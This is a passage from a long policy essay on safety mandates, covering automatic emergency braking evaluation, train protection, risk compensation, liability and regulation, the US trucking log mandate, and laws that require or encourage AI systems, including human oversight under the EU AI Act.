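If 500 equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead and 1,000 get hit from behind, while both numbers are 1,000 for unequipped cars, the reduction is 50%.

The method does not correct for differences in how carefully people drive, because a careful driver hits fewer cars but may get hit as often as anyone else. This bias seems small, since the estimate stayed at about half when AEB changed from an option that some buyers chose to standard equipment that nearly everyone got.

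False activations can make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB brakes suddenly and the car behind hits the braking car, the crash is added to the comparison group. Cicchino's 2017 study found that cars with AEB were 20% more likely to be hit from behind. If that applied to the cars in the PARTS study, the true reduction would be about 39% instead of 49%, and the extra crashes would be harm caused by the system. PARTS reports that later research using actual mileage supported its comparison group, so the error is probably smaller. A regulator should still publish separate figures for crashes in which a car with AEB hits the car ahead and those in which it is hit from behind.

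Once a mandate puts automatic emergency braking (AEB) in every new car, researchers can compare new cars only with older ones, or good systems with poor ones. A phased deadline helps because similar cars with and without the system are on sale at the same time. The regulator should plan the study before the first phase begins.

### A small number of train accidents

The same methods do not work on railways, where accidents are too few. Between 1989 and 1999, trains that passed red signals caused seven fatal collisions in Britain. At that rate, one would expect about five in the eight years after the railways finished installing the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), but there were none.

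If the risk had not changed, the chance of such a clear record would have been about 0.6%. If TPWS had prevented 65% of these accidents, as forecast, the chance would have been about 17%. The record is therefore strong evidence that the railway became safer, but we cannot tell from it whether TPWS met its forecast or did much better. We also cannot separate the effect of TPWS from that of other changes made after the Ladbroke Grove crash, such as better driver training and clearer signals.

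Rail regulators can learn more from near misses. If they received a report each time the system stopped a train, including the train's speed and distance past the signal, they would have hundreds of events to study instead of a handful. Analysts could then estimate what would have happened if the system had not stopped the train.

### Do drivers use up the benefit?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that safety devices might save no lives overall. Drivers weigh the benefits of driving fast, such as a shorter journey, against the risk. If a device makes crashes less harmful, drivers have a reason to accept more of them. A device that cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20% would not reduce deaths if drivers had 25% more crashes.

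Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, before the first federal standards, and used it to predict deaths up to 1972. The actual total was about as high as predicted. Fewer people died inside cars than the model predicted, but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

The result depends heavily on the model. Leon Robertson, a safety researcher, objected in 1977 that the figures included motorcycles and lorries, which the standards did not cover, at a time when motorcycling was growing fast. Later studies had better data. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) compared US states that adopted belt laws at different times between 1983 and 1997. It found that belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant rise in deaths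 among others.

The evidence on anti-lock brakes supports Peltzman better. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with these brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them. Observers who did not know which cabs had the brakes recorded riskier driving in those that did.

James Hedlund, a former NHTSA official, suggested in 2000 that people are likely to adapt to a safety measure when they can feel its effect and have both a reason and the freedom to change their behavior. Anti-lock brakes change how a car responds every time the driver brakes hard, while a seat belt feels the same at any speed. AEB is probably more like a seat belt, because most drivers rarely experience it and few would enjoy relying on it. Frequent collision warnings could be different, since a driver might learn to look away until one sounds.

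The field studies of AEB already reflect part of any change in how drivers behave. If drivers with AEB follow other cars more closely, they hit more of them, and the measured benefit falls. But a study of rear-end crashes would not count a crash in which a driver looks at a phone and leaves the road. Insurance claims cover both kinds of crash, so the institute's lower figures are a useful check.

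### What companies should report

PARTS shows how much data companies can provide voluntarily, but it publishes results for a type of vehicle only if at least three manufacturers are represented, so that nobody can identify a company's results. This rule may have been necessary to persuade competitors to share their data. A mandate can require the same data and let the regulator see which systems perform badly.

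| Data | What the regulator could learn |
|---|---|
| Equipment and software version of each vehicle, with dates of changes | Whether an update made the system better or worse |
| Distance driven with the system on, off and faulty | How often the system is available, and the rate of every other event |
| Each activation, with speed, braking force and what the sensors detected | How many activations are false |
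| Crashes in which the system acted or should have acted | Which dangers it misses |
| Sensor repairs, replacements and calibrations | Whether the system still works after a repair |

Existing crash recorders do not capture most of the data needed to check faults and benefits. Under US rules, a recorder has to save data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A car that brakes at 0.9 g loses only about 5 km/h in that time, so a false activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB) may leave no record if there is no collision. NHTSA's order to report crashes that involve automated driving also does not cover AEB on its own. A legally required AEB system should save a few seconds of data whenever it brakes.

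Such records show where people drive, so the regulator should not collect them from every car. A sample is enough to measure how often false activations occur. If they occur once in 100,000 miles, about 3,300 cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would produce about 400 of them in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Owners could volunteer their cars, and someone independent of the manufacturer could review the recordings to decide which activations were false.

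## Keeping a reason to do better than the rule

A mandate gives a company a reason to reach the required level of safety, but not to exceed it. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as liability for accidents, buyers' choices or the prospect of a stricter rule. Economists have studied liability in the most detail.

### When a maker stops at the rule

Suppose a maker can meet the rule by spending 10, and spending another 15 would reduce expected harm (the size of the losses multiplied by their probability) by 30. The extra spending would leave society 15 better off, but the maker considers only the costs it would bear itself.

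| Who pays for the 30 of harm | Maker's cost if it stops at the rule | Maker's cost if it goes further | Maker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victims, because compliance is a full defence | 10 | 25 | Stops |
| The maker, in full | 40 | 25 | Goes further |
| The maker, but only 40% of victims sue | 22 | 25 | Stops |

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes also has too little reason to do more than the rule requires. If the expected loss of 30 comes from a 1% chance of losing 3,000, a maker that owns only 1,200 expects to pay at most 12. The cap on what American rail passengers can recover after one accident has a similar effect on railways.

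Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned this reasoning into a general model, which appeared as a journal article the next year. Under liability, a company chooses the level of care that minimises:

*Spending on care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)*

Liability alone produces too little care when some victims do not sue or some companies cannot pay. Under regulation alone, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company's product could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

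Suppose one maker's cars mostly travel on fast roads and another's mostly in towns, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. An extra safety step costs each maker 15. It prevents 30 of harm in the first maker's cars but only 5 in the second's. Without liability, the regulator should require the step, because the makers would spend 30 to prevent 35 of harm, a net gain of 5. With full liability, it should leave the step out of the rule. The first maker will take it anyway and the second will not, so society spends 15 to prevent 30, a net gain of 15. But if only 40% of victims sue, the first maker will do only what the rule requires, so the regulator should require the step.

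Shavell proved more generally that using both regulation and liability is usually best, and that the regulatory standard should then be lower than if it stood alone, unless liability is too weak to make anyone exceed it. This supports treating FMVSS 127 as a minimum. NHTSA left out braking for pedestrians while turning because it would have cost too much across all cars, but a carmaker that can add it cheaply may still have to defend leaving it out.

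### Courts, buyers and rivals

In Shavell's model, a company pays for all the harm it causes, including harm that would cost too much to prevent. Under negligence law, it pays only if a court decides that it should have taken more care, and it has to guess in advance what the court will expect. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much care or too little.

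If courts are so unpredictable that the maker in the example expects to lose 40% of cases whatever it does, the extra step saves it 12 and costs 15, so it does only what the rule requires. When courts are fairly predictable, a little more care can greatly reduce the chance of losing, so the maker may do too much. Suppose 20 of harm remains after the extra step, and another step would cost 8 and prevent only 5. If that step also cuts the chance of losing from 60% to 20%, the maker's expected payment falls from 12 to 3. The maker saves 9 by spending 8, so it takes the step, although society loses 3.

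Kolstad and colleagues found that a safety standard can correct some of these errors. They also found that when liability applies too, the standard should generally be below the socially best level, a result they called "startling". They expected uncertainty to be greatest for new technology. Automatic braking is an example, since courts in California and New Jersey have disagreed about whether a maker may be liable for leaving it out.

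Buyers could supply the missing incentive if they could judge quality. A buyer who knew that the extra step would spare them 30 of harm would pay 15 more for the car. But buyers can't test at a dealership how a car brakes at 60 mph, so a maker that spends the 15 may be unable to charge for it. Pedestrian detection is even harder to sell because it protects people other than the buyer.

The incentive to improve a design is weakest where rivals share one approved design. Suppose five makers sell equal numbers of a collision avoidance unit, and each pays only for accidents involving its own units. A correction that costs 15 to develop and prevents 30 in accident losses saves its developer only 6. The other four get the same benefit free once the regulator adds the correction to the standard. This may be one reason the logic of TCAS II changed so slowly. A drafter who prescribes a design should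 therefore also provide money to improve it, for example from a small charge on each unit sold.

### The 2016 pledge

Carmakers spread automatic emergency braking (AEB) through the American market before any rule required it. In March 2016, NHTSA and the insurer-funded IIHS announced a pledge by 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the market. Each company would fit AEB to at least 95% of its vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds when loaded by 2023, and to at least 95% of all those rated at up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. IIHS announced on 2 December 2026 that the companies had met the second target. Stellantis was the last to meet it, reporting AEB on every vehicle it had built in the heavier class over the previous production year.

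The second target was easier to meet than it sounds. It had no separate figure for heavy pickups and vans, so a company could have left AEB off all of them if they made up no more than 5% of its production. Only five of the 20 companies sold such vehicles in the United States. Manufacturers also vouched for their own systems, which had to pass only the undemanding low-speed tests.

The companies still kept their promise. The threat of regulation probably helped, since NHTSA refused to start work on a mandate in 2017 because companies were making progress voluntarily. If so, the pledge is weak evidence of what companies would do without that threat.

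### Ratings and insurers

Safety ratings help buyers judge quality they cannot see. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which began in 1978, gives cars stars for crash protection and a checkmark for each driver assistance system that passes a test. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the share of vehicles with a collision warning that met the criteria rose from about 6% in 2011, when the agency added the technology to the programme, to 92% in 2023. For automatic braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models.

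These figures don't isolate the effect of the ratings, because sensors were also getting cheaper and the pledge was under way. Ratings can also leave a large minority of cars without a safety feature. NHTSA noted that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or a rear-view camera when those features were in the ratings programme but not yet compulsory.

Insurers have their own reason to fund tests. They pay for many crashes in which nobody could prove a carmaker negligent, so they gain from better braking even where lawsuits are rare. An insurer that funded tests alone would share that gain with its competitors, which is a good reason to fund IIHS jointly. When IIHS introduced harder tests, manufacturers improved their systems to pass them.

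But preventing a crash saves an insurer only what it would have paid out. Many US states let drivers carry as little as $25,000 of coverage for injuring one person, a tiny fraction of the value that NHTSA places on preventing a death. An insurer may therefore gain much less from preventing a pedestrian's death than society does.

Automatic emergency braking is already nearly universal, but NHTSA reported that only about 65% of 2022 vehicles met the ratings programme's tests for avoiding the vehicle ahead. It also doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly as they had spread features that protect the buyer. FMVSS 127 therefore adds most by covering higher speeds, pedestrians and darkness, where voluntary incentives were weakest.

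### Why the ratings update came late

A rating encourages improvement only if most cars can't already pass its tests. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to make the AEB test stricter and to add tests of pedestrian AEB, of three systems for lane keeping and blind spots, and of how badly a car's front injures a pedestrian. The changes were due for 2026 models, but in September 2025 NHTSA postponed them by a year.

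The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance, had asked for the delay. It complained that NHTSA had not published the procedure for the pedestrian injury test and had given companies less than a year to redesign cars and buy test equipment. NHTSA accepted these points and said it also needed time to check its tests and build databases. It rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass when a new test begins, since the purpose of a rating is to reward cars that do better. It also gave early credit to 2026 models that passed the new driver assistance tests, so companies that had prepared on time kept their advantage.

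The Alliance also argued that a checkmark gives carmakers no reason to make incremental improvements. NHTSA replied that pass rates had risen, but this shows only that companies work towards a pass mark, not that they go beyond it. The Alliance has the better argument. A score for the highest speed at which a car avoids a pedestrian would keep rewarding progress after most cars had reached the pass mark.

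NHTSA published the first results of the pedestrian injury test in September 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* listed 102 models from 10 makers that met the criteria. The programme's previous major upgrade had been for 2011 models. Drafters can guard against such long gaps between upgrades by setting dates for revising both ratings and standards. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a bill now before Congress, would require NHTSA to review its safety standards every four years, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

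### Truck drivers who kept to their hours

A mandate can also make people less careful about whatever it does not measure. Since 18 December 2017, the United States has required most long-distance truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic logging device instead of paper logs, which drivers could easily falsify. The device is related to systems that brake or warn, but it only records driving time. The government forecast that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

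*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested this forecast by comparing small trucking firms with a control group of large ones before and after the deadline. Many large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them, and eight of these served as the control group. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

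Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often after the mandate. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that inspectors found deliberate violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0% after it began, and 6.0% once strict enforcement started in April 2018. But safety did not visibly improve between the first eight months of 2017 and the same period of 2018.

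| | Independent owner-operators | Firms with two to six trucks | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Up by a similar amount | Slightly down, not statistically significant |
| Unsafe driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |

In the later published analysis, unsafe driving violations at firms with a single truck rose by 26%.

The likely explanation is pay. Most of these drivers earn by the mile, and US rules allow 11 hours of driving in a shift. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 mph has to average more than 65 mph to cover the same distance in 11 hours. Liability may also have been too weak to discourage speeding. An owner-operator often owns little besides the truck, and federal law required only $750,000 of insurance for ordinary freight.

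Steve Bryan of the data firm Vigillo disagreed about speeding. According to CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he found that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry in the eight months after strict enforcement began. He credited tracking systems, often sold with the logging devices, that show employers how fast their trucks are going. Both findings could be true, because an owner-operator has no employer to check the data.

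The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours. Large trucks are in well over 100,000 recorded crashes a year, so even the full forecast benefit would cut crashes by less than 2%, which a nine-month study could easily miss. Elking (2022) also found no reduction in deaths, but a change of 26 would be very hard to detect among the more than 4,500 truck-crash deaths each year. The US Department of Transportation later told Congress it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety, partly because the government had suspended hours rules for some loads during the pandemic, as FreightWaves' *DOT* reported.

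The increase in unsafe driving is the more useful warning for a drafter. Like the railways that cut their speed to 79 mph to avoid installing equipment, the truckers found the easiest response that was lawful or rarely punished. Before adopting a rule, a drafter should ask what else people could change to recover the time or money they lose by complying, and measure those changes too. Here, inspectors could have checked speed as well as hours.

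### Requiring what does not exist yet

A *technology-forcing* rule requires performance that few or no products can yet achieve, and relies on companies to work out how to achieve it. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that NHTSA may write such rules. But it rejected the agency's crash test for airbags and similar devices because the specification for the test dummy was too loose for manufacturers to know whether their products would pass.

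The best-known success is in pollution control. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars within roughly five years. The government postponed the final limits several times, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. NHTSA's attempt to improve truck brakes went badly. From 1975 its standard in effect required computer-controlled anti-lock brakes on heavy trucks, but the early electronics were so unreliable that a court set aside the main requirements in 1978. NHTSA did not require anti-lock brakes on new heavy trucks again until 1997.

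A law that forces manufacturers to develop new technology is safer when an immature product does little harm. A catalytic converter that fails makes the air dirtier, but a brake computer that fails can cause a crash. It also helps if some products already come close to the standard. NHTSA had evidence of this for part of FMVSS 127, since many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the target at speeds above those in its ratings tests.

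Companies must also believe that the deadline will hold. Suppose complying on time costs a maker 15, and missing a deadline that holds costs it 40. It should comply if it thinks the deadline has more than a 37.5% chance of holding. But the more makers wait, the more likely the government is to postpone the deadline, as Congress did for the railways in 2015. A company that invested early may then have spent money its rivals saved. The proposed delay to FMVSS 127 could penalise carmakers that are already close to complying in this way.

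A fee on each non-compliant product lets a regulator avoid choosing between shutting down an industry and exempting it. Since 1977, US clean air law has allowed the government to let makers of heavy engines exceed certain emission limits if they pay a penalty on each engine. The penalty is set high enough to remove their advantage over rivals that complied. By NHTSA's estimates, FMVSS 127 would prevent about $400 of harm for each car sold. Charging that amount for each non-compliant car after 2029 would let carmakers keep selling while giving each of them a reason to comply as soon as compliance cost less than the fee.

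## Requiring the use of AI

In 2021 Congress also ordered NHTSA to require cars that detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. No such system was for sale then, and none is now. One that works may well depend on machine learning.

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II themselves. To build a machine-learned system, they instead give a program many examples, such as pictures of alert and distracted drivers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the correct ones. The finished program, or *model*, can recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in rules, but it is impossible to list everything it will do.

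Laws rarely mention machine learning, even when it is hard to comply without it. FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, does not mention it, but these systems commonly use learned models to recognise pedestrians in camera images. A law can therefore require AI in practice even if its drafters did not intend it to.

### Five laws that require or encourage AI

| Law | What it requires | Can a company comply without machine learning? | Position in December 2026 |
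|---|---|---|---|
| EU driver distraction rule | A warning when a driver looks down for too long | In theory | Applies to all new vehicles since July 2026 |
| US Infrastructure Act, section 24220 | Cars that detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit driving | Perhaps, with a breath or touch sensor | Deadline missed, no rule proposed |
| California AB 2975 | Automatic weapons screening at hospital entrances | Yes, with an ordinary metal detector | Draft rule, final version due by March 2027 |
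| EU Copyright Directive, Article 17 | Best efforts to block copies of identified works | Partly, because matching exact copies needs no learning | In force since 2021 |
| Australian social media age law | Reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | Partly, by checking documents | In force since December 2025 |

The European rule on driver distraction is the most precise. It has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2024 and to every new car, van, lorry and bus since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a warning after the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels 49 m at 50 km/h and 126 m at 130 km/h.

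"Down" means at least 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. The rule leaves out the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. A driver who holds a phone up against the windscreen, or turns round to look at a child on the back seat, may therefore get no warning unless the manufacturer chooses to add one. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the vehicle starts. The system must also work without identifying the driver.

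The rule does not prescribe a technology, but *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that it has made cameras and sensors inside the car critical for compliance. *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (ntv, 2026) reports that even privacy advocates were satisfied, while testers found the beeping annoying. The requirement may spread, because the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on it in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

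The American duty is broader. Under the terms quoted in NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the system may monitor how a person drives and accurately identify impairment, accurately detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work *passively*, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) points out that the law does not authorise anyone to shut down a car remotely, although opponents call the system a "kill switch".

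NHTSA had until 15 November 2024 to issue the rule, and the law allows up to three more years if no standard can yet meet the general requirements of vehicle safety law. In February 2026 the agency reported that it knew of no commercially available product that detects drunk drivers accurately and passively, and it gave no timetable. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the law, reports that the agency had still not proposed a rule by late October. Immature technology is probably the main reason for the delay, but NHTSA is also slow in general. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency had finished 38 of the 57 rules Congress ordered in three laws since 2012, and its staff had fallen from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January.

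Congress is divided. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny the money and let the transport secretary study the technology instead. The committee's vote has not changed the law so far. The Senate's version of the funding bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026), was still a draft in mid-November. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a separate bill to repeal the duty is in committee.

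The California Legislature's *CA AB2975* gives the state's workplace safety board until 1 March 2027 to require weapons screening in hospitals. The screening devices must work automatically, so handheld wands do not count (California Workplace Law Blog, *Assembly Bill 2975*, 2024). Hospitals will have at most 90 days to comply once the rule is final (California Hospital Association, *Assembly Bill (AB) 2975*, 2024). The state's draft rule also calls for hospitals to have written policies, trained staff and procedures for any weapons they find (Occupational Health & Safety, *Cal/OSHA Draft Would Require Weapons Screening at California Hospitals*, 2026).

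An ordinary metal detector would satisfy this law, but many hospitals may prefer AI scanners that let people walk through without emptying their pockets. In a 2024 trial in the New York subway, scanners from the company Evolv found 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans, and gave 118 false alarms. At that rate, a hospital that screens 2,000 people a day would have about 86 false alarms daily.

Australia's law bars platforms from insisting on government identity documents, so some estimate a user's age from a photograph or from behaviour. These estimates are least reliable near the age limit of 16, where accuracy matters most, because a 15-year-old can look just like a 16-year-old.

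### A court sets limits on filtering

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for users' infringing uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to obtain a licence and to block works that the copyright owners have identified. Platforms must also remove infringing copies after a complaint and try to keep them from being uploaded again, though the directive does not mention filters.

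Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike out the duties to block content in Article 17. It argued that a platform could meet them only by scanning everything before publication, which would restrict free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), case C-401/19, the court agreed that large platforms have no practical alternative to automatic filters, but it upheld Article 17 because the law contains limits, which the court interpreted strictly.

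Under the ruling, a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression. A platform does not have to block material if it would need to make its own legal assessment to know it is unlawful, as with many parodies and quotations. Copyright owners must supply the information needed to identify their works. Users must be able to complain, and Article 17 requires a human to review the decision.

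The court gave no number for "adequately". Germany partly addressed this by presuming that certain short extracts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of film or sound and 160 characters of text. To qualify, an upload must use less than half of the work, combine the extract with other material, and earn little or no money. A program can check the length of an extract even though it cannot reliably judge whether something is a parody.

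YouTube's figures show why the right to complain matters. In the first half of 2021, its matching system made about 722 million copyright claims worldwide. Users disputed 3.7 million of them and won about 60% of the disputes. The 2.2 million successful disputes are 0.3% of all claims, but this is a minimum error rate, because many people with a good case may not have complained.

### Lobel's argument for a duty to automate

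Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that lawmakers worry too much about AI's risks and too little about the harm people do without it. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. In some cases, the law would also forbid human intervention.

Lobel proposes that lawmakers compare machines with people in six ways instead of judging them against perfection. The table applies these comparisons to drunk driving.

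| Comparison | Police on the road | A detector in every car |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Catch well under 1% of drunk trips | Unknown until a suitable system exists |
| Scale and access | Reach a few drivers in a few places | Checks every trip |
| Opacity | An officer can give reasons, though they may be wrong | The maker may not know why a model misread a face |
| Tracing failures | Drunk drivers whom nobody stops leave no record | The car can record every reading |
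| Improvement | Officers learn one at a time | One update can improve or damage every car |
| Liability | The law often protects officers and governments | Victims can sue the maker for a defect |

For police, the comparison is between about a million US arrests for impaired driving in 2019 and the 127 million episodes of drunk driving a year that NHTSA cites. The gap is a strong argument for a detector, even one that is far from perfect. But each of the six comparisons gives its own answer, and Lobel does not explain how to combine them when they conflict.

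Different measures of a tool's performance can conflict. Lobel writes that tools such as COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, reduce racial bias overall. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, and no realistic tool can equalise both measures when the two groups reoffend at different rates. A legislature therefore has to choose a measure before it can say that the machine does better.

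Lobel also claims that "virtually no" laws would mandate automation where evidence shows that it works best. This is wrong for machines that protect people from physical danger. Congress required TCAS II in 1987 and positive train control in 2008, and NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 seven months before Lobel's essay appeared. Lobel's own aviation example is also such a rule. Aircraft at cruising altitude must have accurate instruments and use automatic altitude control to fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically.

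The claim is much closer to the truth for decisions about people's rights, such as hiring, sentencing and welfare. Copyright filtering is the main exception among the laws described here, and there the law requires human review.

Lobel quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's prediction that people will not accept self-driving cars that are merely "a lot safer" than human drivers. Lobel finds this alarming and thinks that "a lot safer" should be enough. That seems right for permitting a machine, but requiring its use calls for a wider safety margin, because people who distrust the machine can't decline it and an error in the evidence affects everyone at once.

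### Doctors who cannot overrule the machine

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau describe how malpractice law could create a duty to use AI without any new statute. Malpractice law compares a doctor's care with what a competent colleague would have done. Once a model diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will be hard to defend. The doctor may be liable even if the profession has not yet adopted the model, since a court can find that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt a precaution, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington state's highest court held two eye specialists liable for omitting a cheap glaucoma test that their profession did not usually give to patients under 40.

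Froomkin and colleagues worry that hospitals will have little reason to pay people for diagnosis once a machine does it better, so fewer doctors will learn to do it. When diseases or scanners change, the model will need new examples, but by then most of the available diagnoses will come from the model itself. Its errors can then enter its own training data, and few people will have the skill to notice. Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

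Some evidence supports the first part of this chain. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also did not test the later steps, in which the model's training data deteriorate.

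Even if the whole chain is plausible, holding back a better diagnostic tool would harm patients now to protect patients later. A law that requires the use of AI could reduce both harms by also requiring doctors, in a random sample of cases, to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Patients would still benefit from the model, doctors would keep practising diagnosis, and the hospital would collect data that is independent of the model. This would take doctors' time, so the law should specify who pays for it.

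### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In contrast to Lobel's position, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee *high-risk* systems effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The high-risk category covers many uses in hiring, education, public benefits and policing.

The Act largely leaves AI in cars, aircraft and trains to the laws that already cover those products, which limits its conflict with vehicle mandates. That approach makes sense for emergency braking, because a car at 62 mph has to start braking at least 1.6 seconds before impact, and nobody could review the decision in that time.

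Even when there is time for human review, the reviewer may make the result worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination improved results when people were better than the AI. Most of these experiments used systems that are now several years old, but newer systems are more often better than people, and those are the cases where the combination did badly.

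This supports Lobel's objection to human control as a default, but not removing people altogether, because someone still has to notice when the whole system is failing. A drafter can require human review of individual decisions if the reviewer has time and has information the model lacks, such as the context of a parody. For decisions that take seconds, people should instead monitor error rates and have the power to withdraw the system.

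### Stating the requirement and weighing the evidence

A drafter should state what the system must achieve, without naming a model or even requiring "AI". A law that named a model would soon be out of date and would give the maker the regulatory compliance defence for the model's faults.

The evidence for any mandate has to come from conditions like those in which people will use the system. This matters especially for a learned model, which can fail when its inputs differ from its training examples in ways a person would hardly notice. Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. These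 results were considerably worse than those Epic had reported.

A hospital that can choose its software could have dropped this model, but if the law had required it, the hospital would have had to keep answering the alerts. Before requiring such a system, a legislature should ask for tests at sites that supplied none of the training data, with separate results for the groups most likely to differ from the average.

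### Testing without a complete list of failures

The designers of TCAS II could describe an encounter between aircraft using a few measurements, such as speed, altitude and angle, and build encounter models from them. A camera image of a driver contains far more numbers, and nobody can list all the combinations of faces, sunglasses and low sun that might cause a model to make errors, so a regulator can only test a sample of them.

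The European distraction test covers very few situations. An engineer sits in the car and looks at up to 14 places, such as the left knee and the glove box, once at low speed and once at higher speed. By default, the test driver wears no glasses and has no beard. If the car misses a long glance, the engineer may repeat that measurement twice, and the car fails only if it misses both repeats. If misses are independent, a system that misses one long glance in ten would pass all 28 measurements about 97% of the time.

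The test also does not count false alarms. The rule calls for manufacturers to minimise them but sets no limit. Each measurement starts only after the system has classified the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds, so a car that beeped constantly would fail, but one that beeped for no reason every couple of minutes could pass. Drivers annoyed by these false alarms would switch the system off, and the mandate would achieve nothing.

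The European Commission had reasons to make the first requirements lenient. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) describes the technology as immature and accepts that any system that interprets human behaviour will sometimes be wrong. Manufacturers must also show the approval authority results from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers. These results probably matter more than the short test, but the public does not see them.

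A stronger test would use thousands of randomly chosen recordings of ordinary driving. The regulator would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly, since a company that obtained them could train its model to pass. Another EU rule, on speed limit warnings, already measures accuracy on real roads. The car must identify the limit correctly over at least 90% of the test distance.

A fixed pass mark also becomes outdated quickly, because a learned system can often improve with more data. The Commission plans to adopt stricter requirements for distraction warnings by July 2027, covering repeated short glances and drivers who look at the road but think about something else. Such a deadline keeps pressure on manufacturers to improve their systems only if the Commission meets it.

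### Approving a model that changes

Approval of a model applies to one version, but a maker may want to retrain it every few months. Requiring full approval for each version will leave old errors in cars for years, as happened in aircraft with TCAS II version 7.0. But if new versions need no approval, the original test soon provides little evidence about the cars on the road.

Since 2022, American medical device law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer expects, how the manufacturer will test them and what results it will accept. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but needs approval for anything outside the plan.

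An update can lower a system's overall error rate and still introduce new errors. Suppose an old version misjudges 2% of cases and a new one misjudges 1%. The update may have corrected three-quarters of the old errors and added new ones in 0.5% of cases. People who depended on the old version in those cases are now less safe. A change plan should therefore require the maker to rerun the cases that earlier versions handled correctly and report which ones now fail.

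### Several suppliers and one shared fault

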